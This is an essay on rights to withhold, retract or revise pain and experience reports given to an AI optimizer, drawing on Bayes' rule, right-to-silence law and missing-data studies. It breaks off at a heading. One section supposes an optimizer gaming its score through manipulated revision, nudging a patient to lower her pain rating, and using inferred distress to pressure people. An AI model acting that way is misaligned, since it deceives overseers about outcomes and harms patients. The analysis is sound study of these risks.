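# Rights to withhold, retract or revise reports of experience, and what using them reveals

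## The three rights, and how silence carries information

Experiential testimony is a person's report of what an experience was like for them, or of how good or bad it was. Doctors rely on it when they ask patients about pain, as do researchers when they ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. A powerful AI system whose job was to make people's experiences go well would rely on it too. If the system had no experiences of its own, it would rely on testimony more than any doctor does, because doctors can remember their own pain. One way to keep people in control of such a system would be to give them the rights to withhold, retract and revise their testimony. But using one of these rights can reveal what the person wanted to protect.

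A system of this kind is an optimizer, which chooses its actions to score as highly as possible on a measure of how people's lives feel to them. Whether anyone could build one that certainly has no experiences is an open question. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, proposes building networks to which as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply, partly on the ground that an AI that knows it is not conscious has less reason to compete with people. In a footnote, Hoel adds that such an AI, however intelligent, would know it might be missing something fundamental about life, and considers this doubt good for safety. The doubt also gives the system a reason to ask people what it is missing.

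Watching behaviour or scanning brains probably can't replace asking at the start. In Hoel's account of how scientists test a theory of consciousness, the experimenter uses the theory to predict an experience from brain data, then checks the prediction against what the subject reports. Brain scans therefore have to be tested against reports before they can replace them. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) similarly states, in the notes to its 2020 definition of pain, that pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons and that others should respect a person's report of an experience as pain.

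More reports therefore help the optimizer. But people have reason to be careful about giving them, because a system that knows exactly what distresses someone can use that knowledge to pressure them as easily as to spare them distress.

### One patient, three rights

For example, a patient might have a burn that needs a fresh dressing every two days. After each change, a tablet computer by the bed prompts her to rate the pain from 0 to 10, and the ward's software uses her ratings to set the next dose of painkiller.

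On Monday she leaves the question blank. This is withholding, which means declining to give a report that someone asks for or expects. On Wednesday she enters an 8, and on Thursday she asks the ward to stop counting it, without offering another number. This is retraction, the withdrawal of a report already given. She can retract the 8 without claiming it was false. Suppose she had instead kept the 8 until Saturday, then changed it to a 5 because Friday's much worse dressing change had given her a better idea of what an 8 feels like. This would be revision, which means replacing or amending a report already given.

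If a patient withholds a report, the ward has nothing to undo. By the time a patient retracts or revises the 8, the software has already used it to set a dose, and perhaps to adjust its predictions for other patients with burns. A right to take the number back therefore raises the question of how much of its effect the ward must reverse.

As of October 2026, no law appears to grant these three rights as a package against an AI system, and no published scheme appears to propose it. Older, separate rights do exist. Suspects can stay silent under questioning, research participants can withdraw their consent, and British public bodies can in some circumstances refuse even to say whether they hold a document. Computer scientists have separately studied databases whose refusals reveal their contents. The package is so far a thought experiment, so evidence on whether it would work has to come from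 places where people already hold one of the rights against a court, a hospital, a state or a company.

### What a refusal gives away

Suppose that one patient in five finds the dressing change distressing. Of the distressed patients 60% decline to answer, perhaps because they would rather not think about it again. Of the others 10% decline, mostly because they are tired or busy. Among 1,000 patients, then, 200 are distressed and 120 of those decline, while 80 of the remaining 800 decline. The ward sees 200 blanks, and 120 of them come from distressed patients. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

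P(distressed | declined) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

The refusal raises the ward's estimate of the chance that the patient is distressed from 20% to 60%, although she has said nothing about her pain. This gain in information is the leak. The ward also learns something about the 800 patients who answer. Only 80 of them are distressed, so the probability for each falls to 10% before anyone reads the answer. Of the 200 who declined, 80 were not distressed, although the ward now thinks each of them more likely than not to have been.

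How much a refusal changes the probability depends on the ratio between the two rates of refusal. Here, a distressed patient is six times as likely to decline as another patient. If both groups declined equally often, whether at 10% or at 90%, the probability would stay at 20%. In general, silence is uninformative only if a person would have been just as likely to stay silent whatever they had to report.

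This condition is demanding because how well the right protects a patient depends on how other people use it. She may leave the question blank simply because she dislikes tablets, but staff cannot see her motive and interpret her blank by the habits of everyone else who leaves one. Refusal must also be independent of distress given everything else the observer knows. It might be unrelated to distress across the whole ward but still be associated with distress among patients under thirty, and staff know her age. Even true independence does not guarantee fair treatment, since a nurse who wrongly believes that distressed patients go quiet will still suspect the quiet ones. A conclusion against a person drawn from their silence is called an adverse inference, and people can draw one even when the silence carries no information.

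Real questionnaires seldom meet the condition. De Rooij, Ezendam and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer survivors not participating in observational patient-reported outcome studies*, followed 14,011 Dutch cancer survivors whom researchers had invited to complete a questionnaire about their quality of life. Of these, 69% returned it. Non-participants died at about 1.47 times the rate of participants, after adjustment for age, sex, cancer stage, treatment and other illnesses. This was despite the patients' specialists having already excluded people too ill to take part. Among patients under 50, the difference in survival was not statistically significant. The registry could not verify the addresses of at least 1,256 of the 4,327 non-participants, so some of them may never have seen the invitation rather than refused it.

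Survival is also only an indirect measure of how people felt. Patients who gave one report and then stopped provide more direct evidence. In *Patient-Reported Outcomes Before and After Radiotherapy for Brain Metastases*, a study of 239 people with lung cancer, those who filled in only the first questionnaire reported worse pain and overall quality of life on that questionnaire than those who continued.

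Silence can be informative without being bad news. In *Rural–Urban Disparities in Cancer Care*, non-responders were less likely than responders to have advanced cancer (20.8% against 28.9%) and less likely to have had chemotherapy or radiation. *Symptoms, Symptom Profiles, and Healthcare Utilization in Patients with Hematologic Malignancies* raises two possible explanations for the survival figures. Patients who skip questionnaires may be too unwell to complete them, or completing them may itself lead to better care and longer life. If the second explanation holds, a blank questionnaire predicts a worse outcome but doesn't show that the patient felt worse that day. An optimizer with enough data could learn which pattern applies in each setting, so silence would reveal more about a person who is trying to withhold something.

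Retractions and revisions reveal information the same way silence does. If patients who entered an 8 and meant it are more likely to retract it than patients who tapped 8 by mistake, a retraction is evidence that the 8 was accurate. A revision usually reveals more, because the observer has two reports and can ask what happened between them.

### Three kinds of protection

One response is to make the inference impossible, and British freedom-of-information law has a well-developed way of doing this. A public body can answer a request by neither confirming nor denying that it holds the information. The ICO's *When to Refuse to Confirm or Deny Holding Information*, guidance from the UK's information regulator, tells public bodies to give that answer consistently for a given type of request. According to one tribunal ruling in the guidance, "an inference will inevitably be drawn" from a refusal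 unless the body gives the same answer in every case. So the body has to be willing to refuse even when it holds nothing. If it refuses only when it has something to hide, people will eventually be able to tell, as the ICO's *Can we use this exemption to neither confirm nor deny* warns. A consistent policy meets the independence condition because the refusal doesn't depend on whether the body holds the information. This suits a single authority that can set one policy for all its replies. A thousand patients have no such policy, and if they adopted one, either all of them would answer or none would.

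Databases have the same problem in a simpler form. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example credited to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers, and a program called an auditor refuses any question whose answer would reveal one of them. Someone asks for the sum and is told it is 15. They then ask for the largest number, and the auditor refuses. The largest of three numbers that add up to 15 must be at least 5. If it were more than 5, naming it would not show which of the three it was, so the auditor would have answered. The refusal therefore reveals that the largest number is exactly 5, which means all three are 5.

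In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed that the auditor decide whether to answer using only what the questioner already knows: the earlier questions, the earlier answers and the new question. The questioner could then have predicted a refusal, and so learns nothing from it. In the doctoral thesis *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, Kenthapadi wrote that earlier work had overlooked the leak so completely that an attacker could use some of the proposed auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in the data. The drawback of the remedy is that once the questioner knows that three numbers sum to 15, the auditor must always refuse to name the largest, even when the answer would do no harm.

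The ward would lose information in a similar way. Suppose its software deletes half of all ratings at random before anyone sees them, so that a blank may mean a refusal or a deletion. The probability of distress behind a blank drops from 60% to about 27%, but the ward loses half its data. The software would have to delete every rating to bring the probability down to 20%.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, prove a result of this type for whistleblowers. An organisation that is audited may guess that an employee reported it. Richter and Kusner therefore require that any single report change the probability of any pattern of audits by no more than a small amount, δ. This is a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what a system releases. They show that one natural way to meet the requirement,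 randomising the auditor's choice of target, can never outperform auditing organisations purely at random by more than δ. With this method, a smaller δ protects the whistleblower better but also limits how much the report can improve on random audits.

Another approach keeps every rating and leaves the inference possible, but forbids anyone to act on it. Under such a use restriction, the ward's staff may think that a patient who left a blank was probably distressed, but they may not change her dose or mark her file because of it. Someone has to be able to check that the ward obeys the rule, and the rule blocks helpful uses as well as harmful ones. A distressed patient who declined to answer might have been glad of a stronger painkiller. The loss of accuracy in averages may be small. When de Rooij and colleagues estimated the missing answers in the Dutch data, average scores for daily functioning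 fell by at most 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. Their method gave each non-participant the answers of a participant of the same sex, with the same type of cancer and similar age and survival, so it would miss any unhappiness that only the failure to answer revealed.

The remaining kind of protection removes the incentive to provoke or shape the person's choice. If managers judge a ward by its average pain rating, the ward benefits whenever a patient in severe pain leaves the question blank or retracts an 8. American hospitals had roughly this kind of incentive. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, tied part of their payment to a patient survey that included questions about how well staff had controlled the patient's pain. Doctors worried that this rewarded hospitals for prescribing opioids. *CMS removes pain management questions from HCAHPS survey* (2016), a notice from the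 American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), reports that the agency in charge took the pain answers out of the payment formula in 2016 to remove any financial pressure to overprescribe. Under the version of the change that the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2016) described that July, Medicare would still have collected and published the answers.

The agency was acting on a worry. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017* quotes its concession that there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect". The agency also found it hard to remove hospitals' incentive to shape the answers. It reworded the questions to ask whether staff had talked to patients about their pain, and later proposed cutting those too, after warnings that they could have a similar effect, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response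 to opioid epidemic*.

### Manipulated revision

An optimizer that scores itself on people's reports has an incentive like the hospitals', and the right to revise gives it another way to improve its score. When the patient changes Wednesday's 8 to a 5, she may be correcting a hasty number. IASP notes that people learn the concept of pain through their life experiences, so a later rating can be more accurate, and a rule against changing it would keep the worse one on file. But perhaps she changed it after the tablet displayed a message that most patients enter a 4 for this procedure, followed by a prompt to update her answer. That would be a manipulated revision, an amended report that comes from pressure or influence but passes as the person's own reconsidered judgement. The ward's file and the optimizer's score look the same in both cases, and sending a well-timed message is easier than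 providing better pain relief. Measures against the leak do not prevent this, since a revision can reveal nothing about the patient and still result from someone else's influence. They may even make manipulation harder to detect, because someone has to ask her why she changed the number to tell whether the revision is honest, and her reasons are likely to disclose more than the number did.

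## Silence under police questioning and at trial

Criminal suspects and defendants already have a right to withhold, which consists of two rules. The first is that they can't be punished for refusing to answer the police or to testify. The second, which applies in some countries, is that the jury must ignore the refusal when deciding guilt. Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, separate the two rules because a country can keep the first while dropping the second. On the burns ward, the first rule would let the patient leave the pain question blank, and the second would be a use restriction that stops others from holding the blank against the patient.

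### Two legal regimes

In Griffin v. California (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury in a criminal trial may not treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt. The ban does not apply outside criminal trials, and in Baxter v. Palmigiano (1976) the Court allowed the inference in a prison disciplinary hearing. According to Van Kessel, in *Quieting the Guilty and Acquitting the Innocent*, the Court wrote in Baxter that the privilege against self-incrimination "derogates rather than improves the chances for accurate decisions". Federal courts have since held that a civil defendant cannot lose on silence alone.

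Seidmann and Stein defend this split by comparing the harm that errors do. In a civil case, wrongly taking a dollar from the defendant is as bad as wrongly denying one to the plaintiff. Courts can therefore use any evidence that makes mistakes rarer, and Seidmann and Stein think silence in response to an accusation is usually a reliable sign of guilt. In a criminal case, convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, so evidence that reduces the total number of mistakes may still do harm.

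The Court also protects silence at the police station. Since Miranda v. Arizona (1966), American police have had to tell suspects in custody about their right to silence before questioning them. In Doyle v. Ohio (1976), the Court reasoned that this warning implicitly assures suspects that silence will carry no penalty, so a prosecutor may not later use their silence against them. Seidmann and Stein accept the result but find the reasoning circular, because a government could remove the assurance by changing the warning.

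England and Wales curtailed the right to silence in the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. The University of Manchester's *Pleading the Fifth* recounts that Michael Howard, the home secretary, had announced plans to do so in a 1993 speech. Under the Act, a court may draw an inference when a defendant relies at trial on a fact that he could reasonably have mentioned to the police but did not. In some circumstances, it may also do so when he declines to testify. Police officers still begin the caution by telling the suspect, "You do not have to say anything." They then warn that it may harm his defence if he does not mention when questioned something he later relies on in court, and that anything he does say may be given in evidence.

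The European Court of Human Rights set limits on such inferences in Murray v. United Kingdom (1996), a case from Northern Ireland, which had adopted similar rules in 1988. As Van Kessel summarises the ruling, a court may draw an inference only "in situations which clearly call for an explanation", and the suspect must have access to a lawyer when deciding whether to speak. In Condron v. United Kingdom (2000), the European Court considered the 1994 Act and held that silence must not be the sole or main basis for a conviction.

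The requirement that a situation call for an explanation makes sense because, as on the burns ward, silence is strong evidence only where other people would seldom stay silent. Leshem (2009), in *The Benefits of a Right to Silence for the Innocent*, quotes another scholar, Davies, who proposes much the same test, that courts should permit an inference only when they could reasonably expect an innocent defendant to answer.

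### How silence unravels

What observers infer from silence also affects who stays silent. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods, and described what economists now call unraveling. For example, five people might be worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to an employer. Each can prove their worth at no cost, none can fake the proof, and each wants the employer to think as highly of them as possible.

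If all five stay silent, the employer assumes that each is worth the average, 50. The people worth 75 and 100 therefore gain by disclosing. Once they do, the employer assumes that anyone still silent is worth 25, the average of 0, 25 and 50, so the person worth 50 discloses too. The remaining two average 12.5, so the person worth 25 also discloses. Although all five have a right to withhold, only the person worth 0 still wants to use it, and it doesn't help them because the employer can infer their worth from their silence.

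Unraveling requires proof. If the five could only assert their worth, all of them would claim 100, the employer would ignore the claims, and silence would look no worse than talk. The proof also has to be cheap. If it costs 30, the people worth 75 and 100 still disclose, and the employer values anyone silent at 25, the average of the other three. The person worth 50 would keep only 20 after paying for proof, so she stays silent.

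Unraveling also requires the employer to be sure that a silent person has something to disclose. If half of the people at each level have no proof to offer and so stay silent, the employer's estimate of a silent person settles at about 39. Someone worth 25 who does have proof can then hide among those who have none. Leshem notes that a legal right to silence also prevents unraveling, and defines that right as a rule that a jury may not convict a silent suspect unless other evidence incriminates him.

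People can rarely prove what they report about their experiences. The burns patient cannot prove that her pain was only a 3, so the ward cannot reason that anyone with a 3 would have shown it. Patients who want stronger painkillers also benefit from reporting a high number, while those who want to go home benefit from a low one. Without a shared ranking from best to worst, the ward cannot infer that a silent patient has one of the worse numbers. The ward will often be unsure whether she had anything to disclose, because she may have missed the prompt or not decided how bad the dressing change was.

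The difficulty of describing an experience protects people who stay silent less than the cost of proof protects the employer's five candidates. Proof costs each candidate the same amount, but describing an experience is often hardest for the people who had the worst one. If they are the people who decline, the difficulty makes their silence more revealing.

These obstacles to unraveling could weaken as the observer improves. If an optimizer learned to check pain ratings against heart rate, movement or brain activity, a patient whose pain was a 3 could let it confirm her rating, and a missing rating would begin to suggest worse pain. Constant monitoring would also show whether she had seen the prompt. The optimizer would have to learn these checks from people who did report, so their reports would make other people's silence easier to interpret.

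### Lying as the alternative to silence

When nobody can prove a claim, silence need not reveal what a person is hiding, but lying becomes easy. Seidmann and Stein start from this problem in answering the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in the 1820s that an innocent suspect wants to speak, so only the guilty gain from a right to silence. Seidmann and Stein agree that innocent suspects rarely use the right, but argue that the innocent benefit when guilty suspects use it.

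If a jury can treat silence as evidence of guilt, a guilty suspect who does not want to confess has good reason to invent an innocent account. Jurors know this, so they discount uncorroborated accounts, including some true ones. Economists say that the guilty are pooling with the innocent when both tell the same kind of story. Seidmann and Stein compare this to the market for used cars, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will not pay full price for a good one. Unlike the owner of a good car, who can decline to sell, an innocent suspect cannot withdraw from the trial.

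A ban on adverse inferences from silence gives guilty suspects a safer alternative to lying. Police may have evidence that a suspect doesn't know about, and a lie exposed by that evidence will hurt him more at trial than silence would. If silence is safe, many guilty suspects should prefer it. If 50 innocent and 50 guilty suspects all tell stories that would clear them, and only the innocent tell the truth, half the stories are true. If 40 of the guilty suspects stay silent instead, 50 of the remaining 60 stories are true, or 83%. Jurors then have more reason to believe each story, even if nobody has checked the alibis.

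In the formal model, the police have some circumstantial evidence and a witness who has met the suspect once. The witness never lies but may be unable to tell whether they met at the scene of the crime or on one particular innocent occasion. A guilty suspect does not know which innocent occasion the witness may confuse with the crime, and if she claims to have met him on a different one, his report exposes her lie.

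Whether the right to silence helps innocent suspects depends on the strength of the circumstantial evidence. If the evidence is weak, the jury acquits them anyway and the right helps only the guilty, as Bentham thought. If it is very strong, silence would not save a guilty suspect, so she confesses or lies with or without the right. Between these extremes, the right protects an innocent suspect whose true story is also the lie most likely to work for a guilty one.

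In the appendix, there are three innocent occasions, and jurors convict only if they are more than 90% certain of guilt, because Seidmann and Stein count a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. These figures imply that the right helps the innocent only if the circumstantial evidence puts the chance of guilt between about 69% and 77%.

Of 1,000 hypothetical suspects, 700 are guilty and 75 are innocent people who met the witness on the occasion he most easily confuses with the crime. The witness fails to clear these innocent suspects 5 times in 12. Without the right to silence, the jury must convict in 30% of those cases, since otherwise every guilty suspect would tell the same story. Each of the 75 therefore has a 12.5% chance of conviction, and about nine go to prison. With the right, the guilty stay silent, the jury believes everyone who talks, and all nine go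 free.

The right to silence also helps the guilty, who escape conviction about 58% of the time by staying silent, compared with about 29% by lying when they lack the right. Roughly 200 more of them go free as a result. Even if a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, sparing nine innocent people does not make up for this. Seidmann and Stein claim only that the right may improve social welfare overall, and this example does not support even that.

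The right to silence has a similar drawback in other models. Leshem finds that it makes jury verdicts less accurate, because jurors must disregard useful information. Lang (2005), in *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial*, also concludes that the right reduces wrongful confessions and convictions but lets some guilty defendants go free.

### Do suspects and jurors behave this way?

The argument's main weakness is that most suspects talk. In *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty*, Bibas (2003) puts the proportion at 80 to 90%. He draws on an American sample of 173 suspects, of whom about 12% stayed silent, 42% incriminated themselves and 46% denied guilt or said nothing incriminating. Nobody knows how the guilty suspects among them divided. But if the 50 guilty people in the earlier illustration had split in these proportions, about 21 would have confessed, 6 would have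 stayed silent and 23 would have lied. Then 50 of the 73 exculpatory stories, or 68%, would be true. If the six silent suspects had lied as well, only 63% would be true. The right would still make honest stories more believable, but only by about five percentage points.

Bibas, a former federal prosecutor, thinks suspects have good reasons to talk. Only about 6% of felony defendants go to trial, and barring jurors from treating silence as a sign of guilt doesn't help a suspect whose case never reaches them. The police can still treat silence that way and investigate harder. An early confession can earn a lighter sentence, and a successful lie can send the police after someone else. Lying is also safer than the model assumes, because most lies are as vague as "I didn't do it". The police did not catch any of the 173 suspects in a demonstrably false alibi.

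Seidmann and Stein partly anticipated this objection. They suggest that many guilty suspects talk because they underestimate the risk that the police will expose a lie, just as people buy too little insurance against unlikely events. They add that a right so seldom used cannot cause many wrongful acquittals. Bibas replies that if 80 to 90% of suspects behave irrationally, a theory of rational suspects explains very little. Rare use also weakens the case for the right, since guilty suspects who lie despite having it don't make innocent suspects more credible.

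Stein (2008) defends the theory on empirical and methodological grounds in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, a reply to critics that has the same main title as the original article. He says the right protects innocent suspects who cannot corroborate their accounts. That fits the model, in which an innocent person with an unshakeable alibi does not need the right, but it does not show how many guilty suspects would choose silence.

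Jurors also have the difficult task of being more likely to believe defendants who talk, because guilty people tend to stay silent, without thinking worse of defendants who stay silent. Bibas argues in a footnote that jurors who trusted defendants more for talking would probably also hold silence against them, and so push guilty suspects back into lying. Van Kessel similarly describes the theory as both relying on the right to silence and undermining it. Judges also don't encourage the trust that the theory requires. Bibas searched for a standard jury instruction to trust alibis and found none, but judges do tell jurors to consider what a witness stands to gain.

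In the model, jurors either do not know that the suspect stayed silent under questioning or ignore it. Seidmann and Stein support this assumption with evidence from how suspects and defendants behave. They argue that if jurors always held silence against defendants, changes in the law would not affect what suspects do, and hardly any defendant would decline to testify. But suspects respond to what they and their lawyers expect jurors to do, and those expectations may be wrong. A defendant may also decline to testify because cross-examination would do more harm than silence, particularly if it would let the prosecutor bring up previous convictions.

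Leshem offers a better answer by dropping the assumption that innocent people always gain from talking. An innocent suspect may remember badly, perform poorly under cross-examination or be unable to back up a true alibi. In Leshem's model, some innocent suspects therefore stay silent, perhaps even where the jury can hold it against them. Silence then no longer marks a person as guilty, so jurors have less to ignore. Suspects who talk still benefit from the right to silence, as long as the right also leads some guilty suspects not to lie.

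### What happened after 1994

Researchers came close to a test in England by studying police interviews at the same eight stations before and after the 1994 Act. The earlier study covered 1,785 suspects and the later one 1,227. Seidmann and Stein report that the proportion of suspects who answered no questions fell from 10% to 6%, and the proportion who refused to answer only some questions fell from 13% to 10%. The confession rate did not change significantly. Some officers complained of more "flannel", meaning that suspects were talking more without admitting anything.

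This is some evidence against the view that a right to silence mainly reduces the number of confessions police get. If it did, weakening the right should have led to more confessions. Seidmann and Stein find a similar pattern in Singapore, where confessions fell and denials rose after the government curtailed the right. Estimates of how much the Miranda ruling reduced confessions in the United States range from 4% to 16%, but researchers began collecting data on interrogations only after the ruling, and Seidmann and Stein consider the results too unreliable to settle the question.

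Seidmann and Stein acknowledge that the English figures are simple before-and-after comparisons and that other things were changing. More suspects were getting legal advice, which probably explains why silence had become more common in the early 1990s. Lawyers typically recommended silence before the Act and giving an account after it. The change in suspects' behaviour may therefore reflect their lawyers' beliefs about juries more than the suspects' own calculations.

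More seriously, the researchers did not know which suspects were guilty. Seidmann and Stein interpret the figures as a switch from silence to lies, but innocent suspects who would once have stayed silent and now told the truth would have changed the figures in the same way. Leshem's model implies that there would be some suspects like this. The interviews also cannot show whether jurors trusted defendants' accounts less after 1994, and the claim that the right helps the innocent depends on that.

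In *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, Seidmann (2005) develops the model further and claims that the best data reject competing models but not this one. He also shows that the right could lower the overall conviction rate without changing the confession rate. Data on silence, confessions and convictions can rule out a theory that predicts the wrong pattern, and the English figures count against the theory of lost confessions. But a fall in convictions looks the same whether the extra people who went free were innocent or guilty, so these data cannot show that the right saved any innocent person. Seidmann and Stein had noted that wrongful convictions come to light in only a small subset of cases, such as those that appeal courts overturn.

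### Answers that people could have withheld

Silence can make other people's testimony more credible even where nobody is guilty of anything. This can happen whenever some people would rather lie than answer truthfully, but would stay silent if it were safe. If the 800 patients who answered on the burns ward did so honestly, 720 of them gave a low pain rating, and all 720 of those ratings were true.

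Suppose the hospital then makes the question mandatory, and the 200 patients who would have left it blank all tap a low number to dismiss the prompt. The ward now has 920 low ratings, of which 120, or 13%, come from patients in distress. It has more data but less reason to believe any given low rating.

The benefit would be smaller if some of the 120 had told the truth when they could no longer decline, and there would be none if all of them had. The benefit also depends on how nurses respond to a blank. If they start asking everyone who leaves one what is wrong, a distressed patient who wants to be left alone will enter a low number instead, and the false ratings will return. To keep low ratings credible, nurses have to leave silent patients alone even when they suspect those patients are in pain. Engineers may be able to stop a model from learning from refusals, but nurses and jurors will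 still notice them.

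## Missed reports in studies of daily experience

The refusal rates in the burns ward example are invented, but psychologists have collected real ones. In an experience-sampling study, a phone prompts people several times a day to report how they feel and what they are doing right then. Participants agree to this in advance, yet on average they leave 10 to 30% of the prompts unanswered (Reiter and Schoedel, 2023, *Never miss a beep*). If people mostly miss prompts when they feel bad, each missed prompt reveals something about their mood.

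### When a gap carries information

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance that a value is missing depends on, a scheme Donald Rubin published in 1976. For a single prompt, let Y be the rating a person would have given, X everything the observer already knows about her, and M the event that the rating is missing.

Data are missing completely at random if P(M | X, Y) = P(M), which means that nothing about the person or her situation affects the chance that data are missing. Reiter and Schoedel give the example of an app that sometimes crashes, whatever the participant is feeling or doing.

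Data are misleadingly called "missing at random" if P(M | X, Y) = P(M | X). This means that the chance of a gap can depend on things the researchers know, but among people who are alike in those respects, it does not depend on the missing rating. For example, happiness ratings would be missing at random if older participants skipped more prompts, the researchers knew everyone's age, and unhappy people skipped no more often than happy people of the same age.

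Data are missing not at random if the chance that an answer is missing depends on what the answer would have been, even among people whose other recorded data are the same. This is also called informative missingness. For example, someone might ignore questions about her mood whenever she is in the middle of a marital dispute.

An observer who already has X learns from a missing report only if the missingness is informative, but an observer who knows less can also learn from data that are missing at random. If patients sleep through prompts at night, and dressing changes hurt more at night, a nurse who knows when the dressing was changed learns nothing about the pain from a blank. A manager who sees only the blank can infer that the change probably happened at night, and so probably hurt more.

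Researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether missed reports depend on the ratings people would have given, because they would need those ratings to check. They have had to use substitutes, such as sound recordings, phone sensors and the last rating before the missed report.

### What people were doing when they missed a prompt

Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire (2021), in *Eavesdropping on Missing Data*, had 228 university students wear an audio recorder for a week while answering up to four prompts a day, so the researchers could hear what was happening when a student missed one. They coded 46 variables from the recordings and, across 3,678 observations, found "very little evidence" that missed reports were correlated with the things such studies usually measure. According to Reiter and Schoedel, information of this kind made predictions of missed reports 0.5 to 2 percentage points more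 accurate in this study and an earlier one that measured physical activity.

Sun and colleagues find this reassuring for studies of relatively healthy students. The evidence is weaker for feelings than for activities, because a student who is miserable in a quiet room may sound much like one who is content there.

Reiter and Schoedel had more data and tried to predict each missed prompt. They sent 26,750 prompts to 592 Android users in Germany, who answered 78% of them. They used 402 variables, including personality, location, noise, app use and how participants had answered earlier prompts. Given one answered and one missed prompt, their best model identified the missed one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of this improvement over guessing came from habit, since the figure fell to 59% without the record of each person's earlier answering. People were more likely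 to answer at home and less likely on a train.

Leaving out participants' last reported mood and stress, and their descriptions of their situation, reduced the model's performance by less than 0.1 percentage points. On the burns ward, distress alone would be a better predictor than all 402 variables. An observer trying to tell a patient who declined from one who answered would be right 75% of the time by choosing the distressed patient, and tossing a coin if both or neither were distressed. If real gaps depended on mood that strongly, and moods lasted from one prompt to the next, the effect should have appeared in the German data.

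But the last reported mood could be hours old, and someone may stop answering because her mood has just changed. The phone also displayed a prompt only once the participant started using it, so a person who put her phone away because she felt terrible would not have counted as missing a prompt. Reiter and Schoedel also excluded people who had answered five or fewer prompts, or less than 20% of the prompts they received. This made sense for studying people who took part seriously, but it would also have removed anyone who consistently refused to answer.

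Reinhardt, Mayen and Wilhelm (2024), in *Uncovering the Missing Pieces*, did find a link, but to school grades rather than mood. They sent nine prompts over three days to each of 347 pupils in Austria, who answered 72% of them. Each one-point worsening in a pupil's average grade, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of answering by about 21%. If one pupil answers 72% of prompts, a similar pupil with grades one point worse would answer about 67%. The weaker pupil is therefore about 1.2 times as likely to miss a prompt. A distressed patient on the ward, by comparison, is six times as likely to decline. With a ratio of 1.2, a missed report would raise a prior probability of 20% only to about 23%.

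Pupils' mood at the previous prompt had no significant effect, and the estimate was in the opposite direction from the ward's. A pupil who had felt one point better than usual had 16% lower odds of answering the next prompt (95% confidence interval from 31% lower to 1% higher). For overall well-being, the interval ran from 20% lower odds to 49% higher, which is too wide to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The result therefore doesn't show that unhappy pupils answer as often as happy ones.

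Reinhardt and colleagues describe the gaps as non-random because school performance was one of the outcomes they wanted to study. But they had every pupil's grades, so the data may still be missing at random among pupils with the same grades. They recommend multiple imputation, which replaces each missing answer with several plausible ones predicted from the rest of the record. This can correct a biased average, but someone who withheld her answer on purpose may object to having it estimated.

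### How many gaps are refusals?

Neither the German nor the Austrian study separated prompts that people refused from those they failed to answer in time. Markowski, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Patterns of Missing Data With Ecological Momentary Assessment*, separated the two as far as an app could. They lent phones to 28 people in Nebraska who used drugs and sent them 5,615 questions over two weeks. Participants answered 67% of the questions. The phone was off for 16%, the battery died for 1.8%, and another 15% expired after two hours with the phone on. Participants opened a question and deliberately submitted it without an answer only 23 times, or 0.4%.

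Questions were more likely to expire in the afternoon than in the morning, and in the second week than in the first. Homeless participants had 3.8 times the relative risk of having the phone off, though with so few people the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14. Whether a phone is often off may therefore depend more on where its owner can charge it than on how she feels. Participants were no more likely to miss sensitive questions about drugs than other questions.

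The 23 skips probably undercount refusals. The app recorded a question as expired if someone read it and pressed the back button, and some participants may have turned the phone off to avoid location tracking. Participants also earned more for answering more questions, which discouraged skipping.

Still, if refusals are rare, a null result for missed prompts is weak evidence about them. Suppose that 20% of participants are distressed and that everyone misses 30% of prompts for ordinary reasons, such as dead batteries and busy afternoons. Of the prompts they do see, distressed people refuse 6% and others refuse 1%, again a sixfold difference. Overall, distressed people miss 34.2% of prompts and others miss 30.7%, a difference so small that a study might well fail to detect it. A missed prompt then raises the probability that a participant is distressed only from 20% to 22%. But if the app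 recorded why each answer was missing, an observer could identify the refusals, and a refusal would again raise the probability to 60%.

Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, studied people in much more serious distress, prompting 82 people with suicidal thoughts four times a day for three weeks. Participants answered 78% of prompts on average, and neither their depression nor their suicidal thinking at the start predicted how many they answered. Those with an anxiety disorder answered 75%, compared with 84% for the rest, but this difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) and was one of many the researchers tested. The results for depression and suicidal thinking leave out 11 people who did not return the initial questionnaire and who were more likely than the others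 to have attempted suicide.

At the end of the study, 58 participants explained why they had missed prompts. Two-thirds said they had been too busy, a fifth mentioned technical problems, and a fifth said they hadn't had the phone with them. About 15% said the burden was too high, the closest of these reasons to a refusal.

Kivelä and colleagues told participants that nobody would read their answers as they came in. They warn that live monitoring can lead people to understate suicidal thoughts, or to stop answering when those thoughts are worst, to keep staff from intervening. An optimizer would intervene by design, so the weak links between mood and missed reports found in studies where nobody acts on the answers may not hold for it.

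The researchers phoned anyone who had completed nothing for 72 hours, mainly to fix technical problems. None of the calls uncovered a crisis that needed action. But Kivelä and colleagues suspect that some participants answered more often to avoid being phoned, so a well-meant check on silent people may put pressure on them to report.

### Inferring mood without the report

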